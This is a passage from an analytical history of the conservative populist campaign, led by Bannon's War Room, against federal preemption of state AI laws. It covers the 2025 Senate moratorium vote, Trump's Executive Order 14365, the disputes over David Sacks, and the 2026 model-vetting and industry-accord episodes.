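Republican staffers and conservative technology lobbyists told Nguyen that the result was entirely due to Bannon and Davis. Jason Van Beek of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, said it had gone "basically" the way the two men described it on the show. *AI Moratorium Stripped From BBB* (Mowshowitz, 2025) reports that Grace Chong, an executive at *War Room*, said the programme had helped persuade Blackburn.

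Chong was promoting her own show, and Van Beek's institute was on the winning side. The lobbyists' testimony is more interesting because they had lost and gained nothing from flattering Bannon. But they did have a motive to blame him, because that was more comfortable than admitting that their own side had drafted a clause that didn't do what Blackburn had been promised.

Blackburn's spokeswoman, Audrey Cook, disputed that Bannon had persuaded the senator to leave the deal. In an article a week later, *On AI, Congress Just Provided a Huge Win for Children*, Blackburn (2025) cited 37 attorneys general and 17 Republican governors and did not mention Bannon. Axios' *What the AI pause collapse signals for tech policy* (2025) gives her main motives as Tennessee's AI laws and her long effort to pass child safety legislation. Chow's TIME profile, *Marsha Blackburn* (2025), credits loud criticism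 from children's safety campaigners. Blackburn isn't a neutral witness, though. She announced that August that she was running for governor of Tennessee, which gave her a reason to prefer being known for defending the state's musicians over following Bannon's lead.

The attorneys general sent their letter in May. The governors, including Tennessee's, sent theirs on Friday 27 June, according to Axios' *Republican governors want state AI pause out of budget bill* (2025). Blackburn made her deal with Cruz two days later. The letters must have made the deal harder to defend at home, but they had not stopped her from making it, so something else has to explain why she dropped it within a day.

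The *War Room* campaign and the legal criticism of the compromise were both new on Monday. Transformer reports that advocacy groups, including Encode and Americans for Responsible Innovation, took LawAI's analysis to the Senate leadership that day, while Bannon and Davis lobbied Blackburn. She may have needed both a reason to withdraw and political protection for doing so. The analysis gave her a reason, since the deal seemed not to protect the laws she had negotiated for, and Bannon offered her protection for breaking her word to a powerful committee chairman.

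Bannon's best evidence that he influenced Senator Marsha Blackburn is that he announced her decision to abandon the deal two hours before she did. This shows that he was in touch with her and that she trusted him with the news, but not that he changed her mind. Lobbyists had picked up the rumour four hours before his announcement. *War Room* probably made it easier for her to reverse, and perhaps made her do it sooner, but nobody has shown that she would have kept to the deal without it.

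### Why 99–1 exaggerates the victory

Bannon called the vote "our Lexington and Concord against AI", after the first battles of the American Revolution. Nguyen also treated the 52 Republican votes as a demonstration of MAGA's strength. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favoured the moratorium, gave a more modest explanation, which Mowshowitz quotes and accepts. Chilson said that Blackburn's reversal confused the Republicans just before the final vote on the budget bill. Their leaders knew the clause would fail, so they arranged for everyone to vote against it. They intended the vote to be 100–0, but Tillis voted the other way. Chilson called the underlying contest "a really close win for opponents".

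The Congressional Record supports most of this. Cruz told the Senate that many colleagues "would prefer not to vote on this matter", withdrew the compromise and suggested adopting Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which would have left no record of individual positions. Blackburn asked for a roll call. Chilson describes a unanimous count, but Cruz first wanted no count at all. Either way, most Republicans were responding to a defeat that had already happened. They had good reason to hurry, because the Senate passed the whole bill eight hours later by 51 votes to 50, with the vice president breaking the tie.

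In his speech, Cruz blamed China, Gavin Newsom, the teachers' union leader Randi Weingarten and "radical leftwing groups". He did not name any of the conservatives who had beaten him.

Transformer argued that the moratorium's defeat was a victory for critics of the technology industry but not for the AI safety movement, which worries about catastrophic risks from advanced systems. Blackburn had been willing to suspend state AI laws as long as the deal spared those on children and artists. Transformer guessed that a moratorium covering only laws against extreme risks would have passed. Mowshowitz, who worries about such risks, also noticed that hardly anyone had mentioned them during the fight.

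Nobody can test that bet, but the compromise is good evidence for it. Its list of protected laws did not include rules on dangerous models, and Blackburn signed it anyway. Bannon's warnings about machines escaping human control therefore seem to have had little influence on the vote, which he claimed as a victory over AI.

### The defence bill

Cruz and the House committee chairman Brett Guthrie immediately said they would try again. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republican leaders were considering using the annual defence bill to pass preemption. Sacks pushed for it from the White House, and Trump, who had stayed silent before, now backed it publicly. Insurance Journal's *Dozens of State Attorneys General Urge Congress Not to Block AI Laws* (2025) noted that he had "thrown his weight behind the effort".

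Bannon and Davis went back on the air. Davis was also negotiating with Sacks over his four Cs, so the campaign was now bargaining over terms as well as trying to block a clause.

Much of the summer's coalition joined them again. On 25 November, 36 attorneys general from both parties wrote to congressional leaders opposing a moratorium, according to NAAG's *Bipartisan Coalition of 36 State Attorneys General Opposes Federal Ban* (2025). The next day Matsui (2025), a Democratic congresswoman from California, wrote to the leaders of both chambers opposing any attempt to add one to the defence bill. Ron DeSantis and other Republican governors objected too. UnHerd saw a weakness that still remained after the summer's defeat, which was that the administration was not working on a comprehensive federal system that could replace the state laws.

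On 2 December Scalise said that the defence bill was not the best place for preemption and that leaders would look for another. They left preemption out of the final text, and Trump turned to an executive order, which he signed on 11 December.

*War Room*'s effect on the defence bill is harder to establish than its effect in June. Leaders withdrew the provision before a vote, and no single senator's change of mind decided the outcome. The summer's budget bill needed no Democratic votes, which is why four Republican rebels mattered so much. The defence bill could be filibustered, so it needed 60 votes, at least seven of them from the Democratic side. Democrats who disliked preemption could therefore have blocked it themselves, if they were willing to hold up military spending.

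The populists could keep Republican leaders from facing those Democrats with a united party. They probably helped do so, since losing Republican votes hurts leaders most when they also need Democratic ones. But the governors were dividing the party too, and they had more formal standing than Bannon. His show was one of several sources of pressure, and its effect can't be separated from that of the others.

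### Congress in 2026

In 2026, lawmakers revived preemption by attaching it to proposals for federal rules, including Blackburn's draft in March, the draft Great American AI Act in June, and Obernolte and Trahan's FRONTIER Act.

*War Room* has done nothing in these negotiations comparable to the day it spent on Blackburn. Its telephone campaigns work best against a clause that is about to come to a vote, and listeners have little to phone about while a draft is still changing. After the midterm elections in November, Trahan was asking for a federal floor instead, and Congress had still passed no preemption statute. Any bill that Congress has not passed by 3 January 2027 lapses, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

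## How the campaign tried to move the president, and its attacks on David Sacks

The telephone campaign of June 2025 depended on senators who might change their minds before an expected vote. An executive order needs no vote from senators, so Trump could sign one on any day, after talking to whichever advisers reached him first. *War Room*'s listeners could phone the White House, but Trump can't run for president again, and he had already taken a side. After his silence in July, he posted on 18 November that "overregulation by the States" threatened the growth from AI investment, as Hendrix (2025) reported in *White House Circulates Draft Executive Order Targeting State AI Laws*.

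Bannon also could not criticize Trump as freely as he could a Republican senator. Many of his viewers watch him because they support Trump, and his influence in Washington depends partly on being Trump's ally. The campaign therefore blamed the order on Sacks and warned Trump that it would hurt him.

### The November draft

On 19 November, the day after Trump's post, the administration circulated a six-page draft order called "Eliminating State Law Obstruction of National AI Policy". Axios' *White House floats executive order to rein in state AI laws* described a task force to sue states, threats to their federal grants and new assignments for two regulatory commissions. Transformer published the full text in *Here's the draft Trump executive order on AI* and noted that the order's argument about interstate commerce closely resembled one that Andreessen's firm had published in September.

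Nguyen reports in *David Sacks tried to kill state AI laws* that every agency with a task under the draft would have had to consult Sacks. The draft left out the White House science office, which normally coordinates technology policy, and the federal bodies that test AI models and set standards for them. A technology adviser close to the White House told Nguyen that "power grab" was too strong a term, but that the draft was "definitely a consolidation, as it were, of his power".

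The White House planned for Trump to sign the order on Friday 21 November. Bannon devoted part of that day's show to the draft, and Trump did not sign. Nguyen credits the delay largely to the MAGA reaction. But the draft had also leaked during negotiations over the defence bill and angered legislators whose votes the White House needed. The White House also had reason to wait while Congress might still pass preemption. The order came back within a day or two after House leaders gave up on the defence bill, which suggests that the negotiations mattered at least as much as Bannon did.

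### Warnings and alternative drafts

Bannon's show ran a long segment on the revived order on the night of Wednesday 3 December. The next day Joe Allen told the host Natalie Winters that Trump would "incur the outrage of everyone who believed in him to defend legacy Americans". Nationalists use "legacy Americans" for people whose families have been in the country for generations. Nguyen, in *The far right is mobilizing against Trump AI czar David Sacks*, wrote that the campaign's argument had become "more nakedly far right" since the summer. It also had a narrower appeal, because Blackburn and the governors could repeat a slogan about children and musicians, but few of them would have wanted to repeat Allen's line.

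On 8 December Bannon warned that Trump's technology allies were leading him into a "trap" in the midterm elections, according to Raw Story's *Trump confidant warns him 'detested' allies are luring him into midterm 'trap'*. Two days later Allen said that if Republicans handed the future to Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Musk and Altman, "they're gonna get wrecked". Both men were threatening the party with defeat in an election eleven months away, in which AI would be one issue among dozens. Democrats won control of Congress in November 2026, but midterm results have too many causes for that to prove Allen right.

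Others tried to reach Trump privately. Two people familiar with the White House told Nguyen that Susie Wiles, the chief of staff, had the best chance of stopping him, because he trusted her and she disliked internal fights. Conservatives also sent the White House two alternative orders, to which AI and family groups on the right had contributed. Participants called the effort a "family intervention" in Axios' *MAGA scrambles to influence Trump's AI executive order*. Allen praised both orders on 10 December, although nothing indicates that *War Room* wrote either.

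One draft would have made "human flourishing" the main aim of national AI policy, defining it as national security, middle-class prosperity, family health and human well-being. It would also have given the states a formal role through a working group co-chaired by the National Governors Association. The other draft would have opposed only "woke state AI laws", meaning laws that allegedly discriminate by race, sex or another protected characteristic. Wes Hodges of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, supported both drafts, calling it extreme to strike down every state AI law "just because there are a few bad apples".

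### The order Trump signed

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on Thursday 11 December. The Federal Register's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) gives its text, which has six working parts:

1. The attorney general had 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force with the "sole responsibility" of challenging state AI laws. It could argue that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, conflicts with existing federal regulations or is otherwise unlawful.
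2. The commerce secretary had 90 days to publish a review identifying "onerous" state laws. The review had to cover at least those that make AI models "alter their truthful outputs" and those that force companies to disclose information in ways that may violate the First Amendment.
3. In the same 90 days, the Commerce Department had to make states with onerous laws ineligible for BEAD's "non-deployment" money, which is left over after states have paid for building networks. Other agencies had to consider attaching similar conditions to their discretionary grants.
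4. Once the Commerce review was out, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had 90 days to begin considering a federal disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
5. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices preempts state laws that require changes to truthful outputs.
6. Sacks and the president's science adviser had to draft a law for Congress that would preempt conflicting state AI laws. The draft could not touch state laws on child safety, on data centres (apart from general permitting reforms) or on the state's own purchase and use of AI, nor "other topics as shall be determined".

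The order kept most of the November draft's mechanisms. Sacks and the science adviser would now write the legislative proposal together, whereas the draft had paired Sacks with the White House's legislative affairs director. Several White House officials now had to be consulted on the task force and the Commerce review, but Sacks remained the only named adviser for the FCC and FTC steps. Under the order, a national framework should also protect children, prevent censorship, respect copyrights and safeguard communities, which are nearly the same as Davis's four Cs as Sacks had adapted them.

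Axios' *States defiant in face of Trump's AI executive order* reported that neither alternative draft made it into the order. The populists gained some language and the exemptions, plausibly because of Davis's negotiations with Sacks. But the exemptions limit only what the White House may propose to Congress. They do not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law, or the Commerce Department from calling one onerous. On paper, the task force could therefore still sue over Utah's chatbot law, even though the president's proposed legislation would leave that law in place.

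### What the order could do, and what it had done by late 2026

Preempting a state law requires a statute, a treaty or a regulation authorized by Congress. An executive order only instructs the president's own staff. The law firm Ropes & Gray concluded that states would have good answers to each of the order's legal theories. Congress had twice refused to restrict the states, which makes it hard to argue that it meant to. A state law also does not violate the Constitution just because it affects markets elsewhere. The Justice Department's authority to bring preemption suits was also uncertain, since preemption is usually a defence that a company raises when a state or a private party sues it.

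JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* describes a process in which the Commerce Department identifies a law, the Justice Department sues, and a court grants an injunction. Only the injunction would free a company from the state law. The order doesn't require the Commerce Department to identify a law first, because it lets the task force pick its own targets, as the Justice Department did.

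The attorney general created the task force on 9 January 2026, within the deadline. Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) found in late April that the Commerce review, the broadband conditions and the FTC statement were all more than a month overdue. The FCC could not begin until Commerce published its list. The White House issued its legislative recommendation in March, but it was a four-page list of priorities rather than a bill.

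The delay in issuing guidance on broadband funding affected $21 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *NTIA Needs More Time to Issue Guidance on Non-Deployment Funding* (2026). On 22 April Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick promised senators the guidance within two months. Community Networks' *Lawmakers Press Trump Admin To Stop Waffling On BEAD 'Non Deployment Funds'* (2026) reported at the end of June that it had still not appeared. The uncertainty put pressure on states, including Republican states that needed the money for rural networks, because they could not tell which AI laws might cost them funding.

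The Justice Department's first case was against Colorado, the only state whose AI law the order had named. On 24 April it moved to join xAI's lawsuit, as Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026) reported. It argued that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by making companies prevent unintended differences between races or sexes while exempting programs designed to increase diversity. The argument did not rely on interstate commerce or preemption, and government lawyers could probably have made it without the order.

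Colorado replaced the law the next month. The new one gives people notice of automated decisions, a chance to correct their data and, where commercially reasonable, a human review. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?*, an overview from October 2026, found that litigation was continuing over what remained. The administration can claim some credit for the change, but the industry had attacked the old law for two years, the legislature had already delayed it, and Governor Polis had favoured a federal moratorium.

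In July the FTC finally proposed its statement, again using Colorado as the example. The FTC reasons that customers expect a model to answer truthfully, so a company deceives them if it alters the answers for an undisclosed purpose. Under this reasoning, if a state law requires the alteration, the company cannot obey both governments, and the state law gives way. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) makes clear that the proposal is aimed at undisclosed objectives. A company might therefore avoid the conflict by telling its customers about the alteration. The State Attorneys General (2026) who responded in August argued that models are not unbiased to begin with, so removing unlawful bias does not corrupt an otherwise truthful answer. They also argued that state and federal rules can coexist.

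The order's most direct influence may have been informal. Axios reported that the White House was intervening in Republican states to change AI bills it disliked. Charlie Bullock of LawAI had predicted in November that its main effect would be to frighten legislatures. Some were not deterred, and by October 2026 New York and Illinois, like California, had laws aimed at the largest AI developers.

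In practice, the two most visible federal actions of 2026 came close to the narrow "woke state AI laws" draft that conservatives had offered Trump. The populists probably don't deserve much credit for that, because the order had singled out Colorado's law from the start and the law was already an easy target.

### The charges against Sacks

On the day Trump signed the executive order, Bannon texted a reporter that Sacks, "having face-planted twice on jamming AI Amnesty into must-pass legislation", was misleading the president. Axios published the text in *Trump signs executive order targeting state AI laws*. Blaming an adviser for Trump's decision let Bannon oppose the order without accusing Trump of betrayal.

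The message did not identify anything false that Sacks had told Trump. Some of Trump's remarks at the signing were wrong or exaggerated. He said the order had "great Republican support", though several Republican governors had publicly opposed preemption. He also said that companies faced "50 different approvals from 50 different states", though the main state laws in dispute required disclosures and precautions rather than approvals. Sacks had used similar language about fifty states, but nobody outside the White House knows what he told Trump in private. Trump had also heard the case for preemption from other people, and he kept his views after Sacks left the post, so the simplest explanation is that he agreed with Sacks.

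There is more evidence that Sacks had a conflict of interest. He was an investor with a part-time government appointment, and the draft order would have given him a central role in policy for an industry in which he had money. When The New York Times investigated his holdings in November 2025, Bannon told the paper that "the tech bros are out of control". Sacks dismissed the article on X as a "nothing burger". He had government ethics waivers, so officials knew about his interests and let him work on AI anyway. The waivers rebut the charge that he broke the rules, but they also confirm that he had something to gain. However, lighter regulation would help almost any AI investor, so his holdings don't show that he wrote a particular clause for profit.

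Bannon's broader complaint was that Sacks worked for the industry. The adviser close to the White House who spoke to Nguyen partly agreed, saying that Sacks wanted to keep America competitive but also took a "These are my people" approach to technology companies. The draft's commerce argument also resembled the one from Andreessen's firm, which supports Bannon's complaint. But Doug Calidas of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which opposed preemption, told Nguyen that the experienced lobbyists at Google and Microsoft understood what was politically possible, while Sacks and Andreessen refused to compromise. If he is right, Sacks represented the venture capitalists more than the largest companies.

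Sacks usually defended the policy rather than himself. When the Justice Department moved against Colorado, he wrote, "AI models should not be required to alter truthful output to comply with DEI." That argument applies to state laws that require models to change their answers, but not to disclosure rules, which the order also targeted.

### The vetting order of May 2026

Sacks stepped down as AI adviser in late March 2026 but kept his access to Trump. Two months later the two sides clashed again, this time over whether the government should test powerful AI models before companies release them. Some officials had come to support testing because of Anthropic's Mythos model, which had unprecedented hacking abilities.

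In the week of 18 May a conservative group called Humans First published the letter from more than 60 Trump allies, including Bannon and the conservative anti-AI activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser. The signatories compared the most powerful AI systems to nuclear technology and aviation, and asked for "mandatory testing, evaluation, vetting, and government approval" before release. They also praised Trump's "strong, principled, and pragmatic leadership." Bannon told Axios, "This letter takes us next level." His allies had spent 2025 defending the states' right to regulate, whereas the letter's signatories were asking for federal power.

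Trump had a much milder order ready to sign on Thursday 21 May. It would have let companies volunteer their models for testing by national security agencies up to 90 days before release. Anthropic and OpenAI supported it. Executives were already travelling to Washington for the signing when Trump postponed it indefinitely. "I didn't like certain aspects of it," he said, adding that he did not want to endanger America's lead over China.

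Sacks had telephoned Trump that day. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) describes similar calls from Musk and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. Earlier in the week Sacks had attended official briefings on the order and reportedly said he would not oppose it. According to Politico, he then told Trump that voluntary testing would work like a licence in practice and that a later administration could easily make it compulsory. The second worry is reasonable, since Bannon had demanded compulsory testing in his letter.

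The best evidence for Bannon's view of Sacks's influence is that Sacks helped stop an order officials had negotiated for weeks, even though he no longer held the job. It is weaker evidence that he served "the industry", since two of the leading AI companies wanted the order. The White House was also divided. Opponents of preemption had placed their hopes in Wiles in December, but before Sacks intervened she had rebuked an official for proposing a licensing system like the one for new drugs, saying that the president was not "in the business of picking winners and losers".

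Republican voters' support for regulation did not save the order either. On 22 May the Future of Life Institute published a poll in which 79 percent of Republican voters favoured government testing of AI before release. The institute campaigns for such rules, so its figure may be high, but other polls also show majority Republican support for regulation. In the Senate, a few committed callers could make an official fear voters' opinion on the issue. But Trump faced no vote on the order, and Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg were the ones who reached him by phone that Thursday.

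### Bernie Sanders and the September accord

On 15 September 2026 Bannon spoke after Bernie Sanders at the Pro-Human Assembly, which the Future of Life Institute organised in Washington. Bannon said Sanders had done "a great job of summarizing the risk". Both attacked the power of AI billionaires, and Bannon accused AI companies of wanting to "socialize all the risk" while keeping the profits.

Sanders and Bannon disagreed about most of what the government should do next. Sanders wanted Trump to negotiate a treaty with China to pause advanced AI, and planned a bill to ban superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses human abilities. Bannon wanted to cut China off from American AI completely, with "no chips, no black marketed chips", as Curi (2026) reported in *AI alarm brings Bernie, Bannon together at D.C. summit*. Sanders looked to Congress, whereas Bannon preferred an executive order,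 saying that legislation would be "enormously complicated and take a while", according to Shepard and Birnbaum (2026) in *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*.

Bannon was now asking for help from Trump, the official he had been least able to persuade. The day before the event, Trump had called existential fears about AI "a hoax" and ruled out new federal guardrails. Sanders called Trump's ignorance of the subject "truly embarrassing". Bannon said only that he and Sanders had "a quite different opinion of the president".

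Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump acted, but not in the way Bannon had asked. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page promise to police themselves through "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by their boards. Trump called it "morally binding". Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety thanks to Trump's leadership. Amodei, who had also signed, called the accord only "a start".

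Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports those reactions but none from Bannon. The accord falls well short of the standard set in the letter he signed in May. It makes no test compulsory and gives the government no power to block a release. It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely, and because it is voluntary, it leaves every state AI law in force.
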